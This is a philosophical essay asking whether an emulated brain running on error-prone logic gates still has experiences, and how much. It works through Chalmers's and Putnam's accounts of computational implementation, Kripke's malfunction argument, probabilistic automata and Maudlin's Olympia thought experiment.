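# Running a Mind on Unreliable Components: Degrees of Implementation, Counterfactuals and Moral Weight

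## Running a mind on components that can fail

Nobody has yet built a whole brain emulation. To make one, engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a software model and run the model on a computer. The model would behave much as the original brain did. Some philosophers think such a model would have experiences, and a few of them have asked whether the quality of the hardware could affect how much experience there is.

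Suppose an emulation of a woman with a burned hand is in severe pain when it runs on a perfect computer. The same software is then run on a computer whose logic gates, the tiny circuits that carry out its elementary operations, each give the wrong output one time in a hundred. It is not obvious how the errors would affect the pain. They might make it less likely that anyone is in pain at all. They might turn the pain into some other feeling, or remove parts of it. Or the pain might feel exactly the same, but there might be less of it in some sense that needs explaining.

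### What it means to run a mind

The technical report *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causal dynamics behind them, at a chosen level of description such as individual neurons and their firing. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was gone.

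An emulation need not match its original perfectly. Sandberg and Bostrom allow that emulations may drift from the original, and from each other, through noise or chaos, as long as each stays within the range expected of the original under the same noise. Brains are also noisy and still have meaningful states, so occasional errors do not by themselves disqualify the emulation of the burned woman. But one wrong output in a hundred at every gate is a lot of noise, and a single flipped bit in a computer can change a stored number enormously.

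The woman is still only a thought experiment. Work on mouse and human brains remains at the proof-of-concept stage, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses measures about one cubic millimetre. Researchers are much further along with the fruit fly and have complete wiring maps of its brain. But when hobbyists connected a fly model to video games in 2026, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault pointed out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody had uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains were not conscious.

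For the emulation to be in pain, something like computationalism has to be true, the view that running a suitable computation is enough for having a mind. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, defends this view under the name "computational sufficiency" and lists its opponents. John Searle held that a machine could run the right program and still lack a mind, while Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose doubted that computers could match certain human abilities. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, assumes only a weak version, that a powerful enough digital computer running a suitable program would in fact have experiences, whether or not this is a necessary truth. The debate over unreliable hardware assumes computationalism without defending it. Someone who rejects the view can still ask what would follow if it were true.

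A computation, as the term is used here, is an abstract set of states with rules for moving between them. A traffic light, for example, might have three states. Each tick of a clock causes a transition from the present state to the next, and a pedestrian can hold the light at red by pressing a button.

| Light now | Stored as | Next state, button up | Next state, button down |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 00 | green | red |
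| green | 01 | amber | amber |
| amber | 10 | red | red |

If nobody touches the button, the light goes red, green, amber, red. That sequence is the trace of the run. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, likewise describe a computing system's behaviour as a sequence of states. A trace records only what happened, not what the light would have done if someone had pressed the button.

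A circuit could carry out these transitions using the bits in the middle column. At each tick, a plain wire copies the old right-hand bit into the left-hand place. The new right-hand bit comes from a logic gate, a circuit that turns input bits into an output bit by a fixed rule. This gate takes both old bits and the button as inputs, and outputs 1 if all three are 0 and 0 otherwise. Together, the wire and gate produce every transition in the table. A physical device that works this way implements the computation because its states correspond to red, green and amber, and each state causes the next according to the rules. The device could equally be built from relays, transistors or water valves.

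The emulated woman differs from the traffic light mainly in scale. Her state at any moment is a very long list of values, perhaps one or more for every neuron and synapse. Philosophers call an abstract machine whose states are lists like this a combinatorial-state automaton. Her trace is the whole history of those values while the pain lasts. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running even a mouse brain with simplified neurons would take around 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second, and each operation involves many gates.

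### How a gate goes wrong

The simplest model of an unreliable gate gives it a fixed probability of failure. Such models go back at least to *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) gave at the California Institute of Technology. As Gács (1986) describes von Neumann's model, every component has some constant probability of failure.

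Bostrom illustrates failure with an AND gate, which should output 1 when both of its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. On any given occasion, it follows this rule with 95 per cent probability. The rest of the time, it picks an output at random, regardless of its inputs. If it is equally likely to pick 0 or 1, the random output is right half the time, so the gate's error rate (the probability of a wrong output on one operation) is 2.5 per cent. By the same reasoning, the gates in the burned woman's computer, which are wrong one time in a hundred, would follow their rule 98 per cent of the time and pick at random the other 2 per cent.

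The traffic light's gate can also make errors. At red, a wrong 0 keeps the light red for an extra tick. At amber, a wrong 1 sends it straight to green. At green, a wrong 1 produces the pattern 11, which stands for no colour. If the gate has the same 1 per cent error rate and errors are independent, the light completes a full cycle of three transitions without an error with probability 0.99³, or about 97 per cent. The probability of no error falls to about 1 in 23,000 over a thousand gate operations and about 1 in 10⁴³⁶⁵ over a million.

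A brain-sized program on such a machine would almost never produce the right trace from start to finish. Bostrom nevertheless focuses on the lucky run, in which an unreliable machine happens to go through every state of the intended computation, because an ordinary run combines unreliability with actual errors. Those errors soon stop the machine from tracking the woman's brain, which explains why her pain has changed or stopped without any theory of partial minds. On a lucky run every state is correct, so the unreliable computer differs from a reliable one only in how easily the run could have gone differently.

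Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, divide hardware faults into permanent and transient ones. A permanent fault is a lasting flaw, such as a manufacturing defect, wear from ageing or a design mistake. A transient fault leaves the hardware intact. For example, a neutron from a cosmic ray frees some charge in a transistor and flips a bit, but the circuit works properly the next time. The fixed-probability model suits transient faults but is a poor fit for stuck-at faults. These are permanent faults in which, as *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes them, a point in the circuit stays at 0 or at 1 whatever the input. If the traffic light's gate sticks at 0, the light reaches red and stays there. The gate's errors aren't random, because it is wrong exactly when its rule requires a 1, so "one time in a hundred" could describe them only as an average over the situations the gate meets.

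Many permanent defects nevertheless look random from outside. Vavelidou and colleagues tested more than 3,000 Google servers that were suspected or known to be defective. They found processors that gave different answers to the same instruction with the same inputs, depending on what else the processor had been doing. A single defect could also cause errors in one type of instruction up to a million times as often as in another. This complicates any proposal that ties the amount of mind in a machine to its error rate, because a real machine may not have one error rate.

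Working computers also have error rates far below one in a hundred. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about one chip in a thousand in Google's data centres sometimes produces wrong results without any warning. The median rate among the defective processors tested was 820,000 incorrect outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks. The comparison is rough because this rate counts wrong outputs from test programs, and many wrong bits inside a chip never affect the output. A program may, for instance, multiply the wrong value by zero. Even so, the burned woman's computer is many orders of magnitude less reliable than a defective chip. Philosophers choose such figures to make the unreliability too large to ignore.

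### Four things that "less of a mind" could mean

Someone who thinks that the errors leave less of a mind in the machine may only mean that the machine is less likely to have one. A doctor who learns how bad the gates are might go from 90 to 45 per cent confident that the emulation feels anything. She may then give its pain half as much weight in her decisions, while still believing that any pain it feels is a whole pain.

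Another possibility is that the experience becomes duller or otherwise different, so that a burn feels like a mild ache. David Chalmers considered this in a thought experiment, quoted by Bostrom, in which surgeons replace a man's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. As they do, the bright red he sees might fade to a tepid pink. Chalmers found this implausible because the man would still insist that the red was bright, and a rational, attentive person ought to notice such a change.

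In Searle's version of the same operation, the patient's field of consciousness shrinks instead. The patient goes blind but hears his own voice say, outside his control, that he sees a red object. If this is right, parts of the experience disappear while the rest stays the same, so the woman would still feel the burn in her palm but no longer in her fingers.

Bostrom introduced the remaining possibility, which is the hardest to grasp. The burn feels exactly as it did before, but there is only 0.8 of it. This makes sense, if at all, by analogy with copying. If a second perfect computer runs the same emulation in step with the first, then on Bostrom's view there are two pains that feel the same, and so twice the quantity of pain, although neither woman feels anything worse. He argues that this quantity can also take values between whole numbers. He considers calling it the "intensity" of the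 experience but warns that the word misleads, since a more intense pain in the usual sense feels different to the person who has it. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda Draft 3* lists a related problem as open: whether pains of a fixed intensity could differ in their degree of consciousness, if consciousness has degrees at all.

These possibilities differ most clearly on a lucky run, when no component fails. The emulated woman then goes through the same states as she would on a perfect computer, so she winces at the same moments and describes the burn in the same words. If her pain is nevertheless duller, or has parts missing, her reports about it are wrong. Her reports would still be true if the quantity of pain were smaller, or if the pain were less probable, provided that she feels anything at all. A duller pain is also a relief to the person who has it, as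 a painkiller is, whereas the woman could never tell that the quantity of her pain had dropped.

Whether hardware errors can reduce the quantity of an experience depends on what it takes to implement a computation. Chalmers requires that each state of the physical system "reliably" cause the next, and reliability comes in degrees. On one view, implementation therefore comes in degrees too, and the burned woman's computer runs her mind to some extent between 0 and 1. On the rival view, implementation is all or nothing, so a machine that falls short of the standard does not run her mind at all.

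If implementation does have degrees, should the moral weight of an emulated mind fall in proportion to the error rate of the machine that runs it? A being's moral weight is the factor by which we multiply its welfare when adding it to the welfare of others. The choice of error rate could matter a great deal. If gates are wrong one time in a hundred, a discount equal to the error rate of a single gate would leave the woman's pain with 99 per cent of its full weight, but a discount based on the chance of completing a thousand gate operations without an error would leave it with less than a hundredth of one per cent.

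## When a physical system counts as running a given computation

How far a faulty computer runs the burned woman's mind depends on what running a mind requires. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, runs every finite-state automaton without inputs. A finite-state automaton (FSA) is an abstract machine with a finite set of states and a rule that fixes which state follows which. A system is open if its surroundings can affect it. If running the right automaton is enough for a mind, and rocks run all of them, then rocks have minds. Putnam concluded that computation could not be the foundation of a theory of mind.

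### Putnam's rock

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, lays out Putnam's proof before attacking it. The proof aims to show that between 12:00 and 12:07 a rock runs an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, producing the sequence ABABABA at one letter a minute. Putnam assumes that the rock's exact physical condition never repeats, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. He can therefore group the rock's conditions by minute into seven collections, s₁ to s₇, that don't overlap. He then defines a physical state a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and a physical state b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", so over the seven minutes the rock goes a, b, a, b, a, b, a. If a is paired with A and b with B, the rock has run the automaton.

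The same method works for any inputless automaton, however complicated. We write out its trace, divide the rock's history into one interval for each step, and use "or" to join the intervals that correspond to the same state.

Many readers object that a and b are not real states of the rock, only arbitrary lists. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it. He objects instead to Putnam's treatment of the transitions. Putnam has shown only that whenever the rock was in a during those seven minutes, it went on to b. Chalmers requires what he calls a strong conditional: if the system were in a, it would go to b, however it came to be in a.

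The rock does not meet this demand even for the transitions it actually made. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a condition that belongs to neither a nor b. Putnam argued that a mathematically omniscient being could work out each state of the rock from the one before, but this being would also need to know everything that would strike the rock during the next interval. Chalmers rules that information out because he requires the present state and the laws of nature to determine what comes next.

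Putnam's recipe also fails for transitions the rock never made. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, which lead to each other. A run that starts at A never visits them, so the recipe, which reproduces only that run, pairs them with nothing in the rock. Nothing about the rock then makes it true that C would lead to D. Chalmers compares such a system to a wind-up toy or a videotape of his life, which could go through the right sequence of states without being a cognitive system.

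The usual reply to Putnam is still that a system runs a computation only if it would also have responded correctly to other inputs. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a device that gets from 3 and 3 to 9, which is a multiplier only if it would have given the right products for other numbers too. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) similarly requires that perturbing a system's mechanisms make systematic differences to its later states. Matching a sequence of states to a computation afterwards is not enough. Tim Maudlin has questioned why transitions that never happen should matter to what anyone feels, but Chalmers treats them as part of what a computation is.

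### Clocks, dials and recorders

After refuting Putnam's argument, Chalmers repairs it as well as he can. He supposes that the rock contains a clock, a part that reliably passes through a series of different states whatever happens around it. He also supposes that it contains a dial, a part with many settings that stays at whichever one it is on. [3, 1] stands for the state in which the clock is at its third reading and the dial is at 1.

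On the actual run the dial is at 1, so we pair [1, 1] with A, [2, 1] with B, [3, 1] with A, and so on. We use the other dial settings for the automaton's unused states, pairing [1, 2] with C, [2, 2] with D and [3, 2] with C. Every strong conditional now holds. If the rock is in any state paired with A, the next tick takes it to a state paired with B. If the dial had been at 2, the rock would have alternated between states paired with C and D, as the automaton requires. The clock must never run out of readings, because a last reading would have no successor, but Chalmers thinks continuous physical systems probably contain such clocks. So any system with this kind of clock and a dial implements every inputless FSA.

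Reliability cannot be all that separates a mind from a rock, because a good clock can satisfy its state-transition conditionals far more dependably than a brain does, and no computationalist wants to say that a rock with a clock and a dial thinks. Chalmers attributes the problem to the use of automata without inputs. The states of a finite-state automaton of this kind form unbranching chains that end in loops, and a clock already has nearly all of that structure.

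Inputs make the chains branch, but a version of the trick still works. Chalmers adds an input memory, such as a recorder, that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. Any system with a dial and a recorder then implements every FSA that would give the same outputs for the same inputs. In one of his examples, a machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives, while a second machine tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. With a dial and a recorder attached, the first machine implements the prime-tester. The trick works because each state of an FSA is a single label with no internal structure, so one physical state can stand in for an entire history.

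### Machines with parts

Chalmers's remedy is the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA). Its state is a list of components [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], each of which can take a finite number of values. For each component there is a rule that gives its new value from the old values of all the components together with the input, although in practice most components depend on only a few others. Inputs and outputs can be lists too. Putting together his two statements of the definition, a physical system P implements a CSA M if:

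1. the internal states of P divide into components [s¹, s², …, sⁿ], each occupying its own physical region;
2. there is a mapping from the values of each physical component to the values of the matching component of M, and similar mappings for inputs and outputs; and
3. for every transition rule of M, if P is in an internal state and receives an input that map to the state and input in the rule, this reliably causes P to enter an internal state and produce an output that map to the ones the rule prescribes.

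The traffic light is a small example. Its left component is the wire's bit, and its right component is the gate's bit. The input is the button, and we can ignore the lamps.

| Old state [left, right] | Next state, button up | Next state, button down |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] (red) | [0, 1] | [0, 0] |
| [0, 1] (green) | [1, 0] | [1, 0] |
| [1, 0] (amber) | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| [1, 1] (no colour) | [1, 0] | [1, 0] |

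The bottom row is there because the components of a CSA vary independently. If each bit can be 1, the device must respond correctly when both are 1, even though a working light never enters that state. The definition therefore requires all eight transitions, although the light uses only three of them on a night when nobody presses the button.

Even this test is fairly demanding. Each of the eight combinations of state and input could lead to any of four states, so there are 4⁸, or 65,536, possible tables. A device wired at random would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching this one. For an automaton with 1,000 components of ten values each, Chalmers puts the chance below 1 in (10¹⁰⁰⁰) raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

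Adding a recorder no longer helps much either. To fake the traffic light this way, each component would have to store the histories of both components along with the input, so that each stored record could have come from only one earlier state and input. The record would roughly double in length at every tick and be about 10³⁰ times as long after a hundred ticks. With three components it would triple at every tick, and Chalmers calculates that it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after a hundred. A fake brain would outgrow the known universe within a fraction of a second of simulated life. Chalmers admits that such a system still logically satisfies his definition. He would like to exclude it, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open. He also suspects that requiring separate regions is too strict, since an ordinary computer with virtual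 memory moves its data from place to place.

Others think the definition admits more than these giants. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, suggests that finite CSAs without inputs have trivial implementations very similar to those that Chalmers introduced CSAs to avoid. This would be awkward for Chalmers, who offers inputless CSAs as one way to describe a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed. An emulation cut off from any simulated body is in much the same position. He can also describe such a person as still having inputs, such as possible stimulation of the visual cortex, even though none arrives. There are similar results for neural networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem by Sutter and colleagues that any algorithm counts, under a suitable translation, as an abstract description of any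 network that meets some minimal assumptions.

These are all worries that the test counts too many systems as running a given computation. Unreliable hardware raises the worry that it counts too few, because the burned woman's computer has the right parts in the right arrangement and may still fail the test.

### What "reliably" allows

Suppose, as before, that the traffic light's gate gives the wrong output one time in a hundred while its wire is perfect. The gate contributes to all eight transitions, so each happens correctly 99 per cent of the time. If "reliably" means without exception, the light follows none of the table's rules reliably and so does not implement the automaton, even on a night when the gate makes no errors.

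In 1996 Chalmers worded the requirement a little more loosely, writing that a system in state a must go to b in "all (or perhaps most) situations", however similar or dissimilar to the actual one. Someone could rely heavily on "or perhaps most" to argue that the noisy light still counts as running the computation.

If "most" means more than half, the test is very lenient. A gate that errs 49 per cent of the time passes, although its inputs have almost no influence on its output. But every transition must still occur in most of the situations in which it should. A gate stuck at 0 gives the right output for seven of the eight combinations of old bits and button, so it errs in 12.5 per cent of them, but it fails the test because a light at red with the button up never turns green. A gate that errs at random 12.5 per cent of the time passes. So even on this lenient reading, an average error rate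 is not enough to determine whether a machine implements a computation.

The size of the machine also matters. Chalmers states his condition for whole states, but allows it to be stated for a single component when that component depends on only a few others. The two versions agree when the parts are perfect, but not when they are noisy. In a CSA with one gate per component, each with an independent 1 per cent error rate, every component is correct in 99 per cent of situations, however many components there are. But the whole state of n components is correct with probability 0.99ⁿ, which drops below one half at 69 components. The burned woman's computer therefore easily meets the component-by-component condition for implementing her mind, but falls far short of the whole-state condition.

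The definition also does not specify which situations count, or how heavily. A gate might work perfectly in a cool room and fail whenever it overheats, so whether it works in most situations depends on how many of them are hot. Chalmers says that one might or might not exclude extraordinary environments.

Rescorla's *A Theory of Computational Implementation* (2016) holds that a physical system implements a computational model just when the model accurately describes it. An idealized model may be useful even if nothing literally realizes it. Rescorla rejects Chalmers's view that causal structure is all that matters. A machine with the causal structure of an elevator that turns a red lamp on and off instead of moving between floors is not, he thinks, an elevator. But he agrees that a system must reliably conform to the model's transition rules. His account requires a system to start in the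 right state unless there is interference or malfunction, but it makes no such exception for transitions.

### Malfunction

A calculator that makes an error once a year is still a calculator, so it might seem that the requirement on transitions needs an exception for malfunctions too. Saul Kripke argued in a 1984 lecture that such an exception is not enough. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) sets out his argument from a transcript.

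Every concrete machine sometimes goes wrong and eventually breaks down, so no machine gives the product of every pair of numbers. A calculator's actual outputs therefore fit other functions as well as they fit multiplication. One of these, "nultiplication", agrees with multiplication for numbers below some enormous N and gives zero for the rest. Kripke observed that malfunctioning is not a physical property of a device. A device malfunctions only relative to a program, and what counts as a breakdown relative to one program may be correct operation relative to another. Saying that a calculator multiplies because it would always give the product if it did not malfunction therefore already assumes which program it is running. For a calculator, the designer's intentions determine the program, but the brain had no designer.

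The problem already arises for the traffic light with its gate stuck at 0. It is a broken implementation of the original table but a flawless implementation of a different CSA, whose rule for the right component is "become 0".

Stabler (1987) replied in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* that a very minor elaboration of the standard account is enough to meet Kripke's criticisms. The elaboration is that what counts is how the system would behave when working normally. This is little help in the case of the burned woman, because errors are part of her computer's normal operation. The gates themselves produce errors at a steady rate. If "normal" instead meant "as the engineers intended", the existence of her pain would depend on theintentions of whoever designed the circuit.

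In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers answered the objection more bluntly, saying that a system that malfunctions no longer implements the computation. This answer doesn't require saying what the system was supposed to do. On this view, when the traffic light's gate stuck, the device stopped implementing one CSA and began implementing another. For permanent faults, this answer is simple and seems right.

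Transient faults are harder, because a malfunction could be either an event or a standing tendency. If it is an event, the noisy light fails to implement its automaton only on ticks when the gate gives a wrong output. A lucky run contains no such ticks, so the woman's computer implements her mind in full. But the strong conditionals concern what would happen, and the gate has a 1 per cent chance of error on every tick, including those when its output is right. If that tendency is the malfunction, her computer never implements her mind at all. The second reading fits Chalmers's theory better, because his case against the rock depended on what would have happened if conditions had been different.

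The same reply requires the transitions to hold only under suitable background conditions. Some such qualification is hard to avoid, because no computer works without power or inside a furnace. It might also excuse some errors. If a gate goes wrong only when a neutron strikes it, one could count the absence of neutrons as a background condition and call the gate perfectly reliable. But this cannot extend to every cause of error, because any gate follows its rule if nothing makes it deviate, and a qualification that broad would again count the rock as running the computation. Chalmers refused to let Putnam hold fixed everything that struck the rock during the next interval. A permissible background condition would have to be general, like a range of temperatures, and one that someone could state without knowing how the particular run turned out. Random noise inside the gates of the woman's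 computer is not a background condition in this sense.

Chalmers also conceded in 2012 that there is a place for approximate mappings between computations and physical systems. He had partly accepted this in his earlier paper, where he wrote that physical systems can only approximately implement computations over continuous quantities because they are noisy. He did not think this mattered for artificial minds, since brains are noisy too, and a good discrete simulation would behave as the brain might have behaved if its noise had been slightly different. Once approximation is allowed, one can ask how close it has to be and try to quantify that closeness.

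Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems*, holds for a different reason that full implementation is always a matter of degree. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can work on inputs of any length, while a pocket calculator might stop at six digits. No physical device can handle every input, and Schweizer sees no principled place to draw a line between one input and twenty trillion. This limit is on the range of counterfactual inputs a device can handle, and it would remain even if every component were perfect. It need not affect an emulated brain, because a CSA with finitely many components has finitely many transitions, and a large enough machine could get all of them right.

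Schweizer's treatment of error bears more directly on the woman's case. A device might add correctly on 50,000 test inputs but, because of a hidden fault, give wrong answers for some larger ones. We can describe it as computing addition with errors or as computing some other function correctly, and Schweizer thinks there is no fact about which it is doing. He distinguishes implementing a whole formalism from performing a single computation, which requires only the correct series of states. So on a lucky run, the woman's computer would fully perform the computation. But he also thinks that computational descriptions are human conventions. Her pain does not seem to be a matter of convention, so his verdict is of little use to someone who wants to know whether she is in pain.

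### A different automaton, run perfectly

The noisy traffic light can be described as an exact implementation of a probabilistic automaton. Chalmers notes that simple changes to the definition would extend it to such automata, and Rescorla says that extending his own account to probabilistic models is straightforward. The rules of a probabilistic CSA assign probabilities to the possible next states, instead of naming a single next state as an ordinary CSA's rules do. A physical system implements a probabilistic CSA if, whenever the system is in the state and receives the input that a rule describes, it moves to each possible next state with the probability the rule assigns.

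The noisy light implements one of these exactly. Under its rules, a light at red with the button up goes to green with probability 0.99 and stays at red with probability 0.01. A light at green goes to amber with probability 0.99 and to the colourless state [1, 1] with probability 0.01. A light at amber goes to red with probability 0.99 and straight to green with probability 0.01. A light that stays at red for an extra tick is still following these rules, because they give that outcome a 1 per cent chance.

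Chalmers required strong conditionals because he wanted transitions to be lawful, rather than to happen by luck between 12:00 and 12:07 on one day. A fixed probability is lawful in that sense. The gate would have a 99 per cent chance of the right output tomorrow, in another room and from any starting state. In principle, then, a noisy machine that obeys stable statistical laws implements some probabilistic CSA perfectly. Some of the defective Google processors, however, gave different answers to the same instruction depending on what they had been doing, so a CSA that described one of them exactly would need extra components to track that history.

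So we need not suppose that a system can partly run a computation. The burned woman's computer fully runs a different, noisier CSA, rather than running her original one to degree 0.99 or any other degree. The question is whether running the noisier CSA is enough for the same mind.

Computationalism alone does not settle whether a system with unreliable components has a mind. Chalmers states it as the claim that there is a class of automata whose implementations all have minds, which leaves open how broad that class is. His argument that experience survives the replacement of neurons by chips does not settle the question either, because it covers only changes that preserve the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts. Replacing a perfect gate with one that errs changes that pattern.

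The class can hardly contain just one automaton per mind. Brains are noisy, so an exact description of the woman's own brain would be a probabilistic CSA, and a perfectly deterministic emulation would fail to implement it because it would be too reliable. Someone who thinks the deterministic emulation would still be in the same pain as her already accepts that different automata can suffice for the same experience. Chalmers's remark about noise gives a reason to accept this for errors no larger than the brain's own fluctuations, but not for errors as frequent as those in the woman's computer.

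If the error rate of every gate rises gradually from zero, each rate gives a slightly different probabilistic combinatorial-state automaton (CSA). At zero, the machine runs the original program. At 50 per cent, each gate's output is independent of its inputs, so the gates no longer pass any influence from one part of the machine to another, and very little is left of the causal organization on which Chalmers bases the mind. Between these rates, the mind either stops abruptly or changes or diminishes by degrees. The probabilistic description makes implementation exact, but it leaves open which automata are enough for a mind, and whether there is a cut-off or a gradual decline among them.

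### Does anything implement an idealized computation?

An advocate of all-or-nothing implementation might keep the original program and insist on exactness. An argument in Michael Kirchhoff's book *The Idealized Mind* (2025) would make this position harder to defend. As Kirchhoff restates it in *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, no physical system can implement a computation whose abstract characterization is idealized. His example is the Laplacian of a Gaussian, an operation that models of vision use to find edges in an image. Its mathematical definition involves a bell curve that extends to infinity, exact second derivatives and real numbers of infinite precision, none of which exist in a brain. Kirchhoff regards talk of the brain computing the operation as a useful idealization, like the physicist's frictionless plane. In a passage from the book quoted in Maley's *Comments on The Idealized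 Mind*, he extends the point to Chalmers's account, whose transition rules he takes to belong to the model and not to the nervous system.

Maley worries that the argument would apply equally to electronic circuits, so that nothing ever computes. Egan makes the same point about noise in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*. All physical systems are noisy, so if noise means that brains do not literally compute, laptops do not either. She thinks an argument with that result proves too much, and prefers to say that computational descriptions are approximately true.

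Kirchhoff denies that he is committed to saying no physical system computes. He says a physical computer cannot compute the idealized operation but can approximate it to any chosen finite precision. He does deny that computational models give any evidence that nervous systems compute. His qualification is reasonable, but if a computer can compute without being exact, it is hard to see why noise should count against brains in particular.

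The argument is also weaker against a CSA than against the Laplacian of a Gaussian, because a finite CSA contains no infinite curves or real numbers. The traffic light has two bits, and a bit can tolerate a lot of physical variation. If any voltage below 0.3 counts as 0 and any voltage above 0.7 counts as 1, a reading of 0.12 instead of the intended 0.1 does not change the state. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) describes this as robustness. It first defines implementation by an exact condition, that letting the physical system evolve and then reading off its abstract state must give the same result as reading off the state first and then applying the abstract rule. For real systems, it adds that the physics must carry each region of physical states into the right successor region despite noise. Parts that are never in exactly the same condition twice can therefore implement a discrete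 rule exactly.

A rare disturbance can still be large enough to turn a 0 into a 1. Good engineering makes such errors extremely uncommon, but a cosmic ray can cause one even in a sound chip. If the mere possibility of one error disqualifies a machine, then the burned woman's computer does not run her mind, and neither does the best computer anyone could build. Her brain, which is far noisier than a good chip, would not implement any deterministic program either. A computationalist who holds that implementation is all or nothing, and who does not move to probabilistic automata, therefore has to tolerate some errors and say how many. Wherever the limit falls, two computers could differ in gate error rate by one part in a trillion and both go through every state of the woman's burn without a mistake, yet only one of them would be running her mind.

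## Whether transitions that never happen matter

Chalmers raised two objections to Putnam's rock example. A passing cloud could have stopped the rock from making the transitions it did make, and nothing in the rock corresponded to the automaton's unused states. Philosophers often treat these as one objection, under the name "counterfactual robustness", because both concern what would have happened in other circumstances, but a machine can be open to only one of them.

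The complaint about the cloud concerns reliability, the probability that a system makes the specified transition from its actual state and input. We judge it by holding that state and input fixed while chance or the surroundings vary. The complaint about unused states concerns counterfactual range, which is how many of the computation's other states and inputs the system would have handled correctly. A single definition can require both, as does the account Campbell and Yang favour in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?* On that account, a system computes a function if it would "reliably evolve" into the right output state from any possible input state.

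Suppose nobody presses the traffic light's button all night, so the light only goes from red to green to amber and back to red. Four different machines could produce that sequence.

| | Would have handled the unused states and inputs too | Would not have |
|---|---|---|
| **Right next state is certain** | Ordinary computer: the light with a perfect gate | Replay device: a music-box drum whose pins set the bits to red, green and amber in turn, whatever the button does |
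| **Right next state depends on luck** | Noisy computer: the light whose gate errs one time in a hundred | Random device: two coins, tossed at every tick to set the two bits |

On a quiet night the drum is more reliable than the noisy light. But if someone pressed the button at red, the drum would go to green anyway. The coins give the right next state one time in four, so they complete a full cycle of three transitions correctly one time in 64.

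Range depends partly on reliability. At an error rate of 50 per cent, the noisy gate's output does not depend on its inputs, so it no longer makes sense to ask which unused transitions it would have got right. But a system can be reliable without any range, as the drum shows.

### Maudlin's Olympia

The best-known argument against caring about range comes from Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, who asks how little a machine could do and still be conscious. He works with Turing machines, which read and write symbols on a tape one place at a time. His argument sets out three claims that a computationalist would like to hold together:

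1. Sufficiency: for any experience, such as a toothache, there is a program and a starting tape such that any machine running that program on that tape has the toothache while it runs.
2. Necessity: a system has the toothache only if it is performing some nontrivial computation.
3. Supervenience: two systems that go through exactly the same physical activity over some period have the same experiences over that period.

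Supervenience looks plausible because pains happen at particular times, and stimulating a brain at a particular time can produce one. Supervenience implies that an inert object, one that doesn't causally interact with a machine, can't give the machine a toothache or take one away. Maudlin then describes a machine for which the three claims cannot all be true.

Maudlin starts with an ordinary machine called Klara that runs the toothache program. Klara's tape is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty, and Klara reads a trough by lowering a float into it. The program doesn't depend on where the troughs stand, so Maudlin rearranges them in the order Klara visits them on this run. If Klara comes back to a trough, he puts a duplicate at the later place in the row and connects the two with a pipe, so filling or draining one does the same to the other.

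An arm can now do Klara's work. It moves along the row from left to right, filling some troughs from a hose and knocking the plugs out of others, and it leaves the water exactly as Klara would have. But the arm would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained, so it is a replay device, and the necessity claim implies that it has no toothache.

Maudlin next adds machinery to supply the missing range. He fixes a float beside each trough, latched at the water level the trough should have when the arm arrives. The arm releases the latch as it passes, and the float moves only if the level differs from the expected one. Its movement pulls a chain that removes a block of wood from the gears of a spare copy of Klara. Each step has its own spare copy, frozen in the state the program has reached by that step, so the copy can take over while the arm shuts down. Maudlin calls the whole machine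 Olympia, and counts it as being in a given state if the arm is over the matching trough or a released copy of Klara is in that state.

Olympia would respond correctly to any tape, so it runs the toothache program and, by the sufficiency claim, has the toothache. On the actual run, though, only the arm and the latches are active. No float moves, the chains hang slack and every copy of Klara stands still. Olympia's activity is therefore the same as the arm's would be without the spare machinery, yet Olympia has a toothache and the arm alone doesn't, which contradicts supervenience.

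Maudlin describes two much smaller changes for anyone who suspects that removing so much machinery must alter the physical activity somehow. In the first, he slides a thin strip of metal between the gear teeth of each frozen copy, where it touches nothing. If a float released one of the copies, its gears would now jam, so Olympia has lost its range and with it the toothache. In the second, he lets the chains rust. At some moment they become too weak to pull out the blocks, and the toothache has to stop then, although nothing in Olympia moves any differently.

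If implementation has degrees, the rusting chains could be a little less strange. The probability that a chain would hold if pulled falls gradually, so the amount of toothache could fall gradually too, though it would still fall because of the rusting of chains that nothing pulls.

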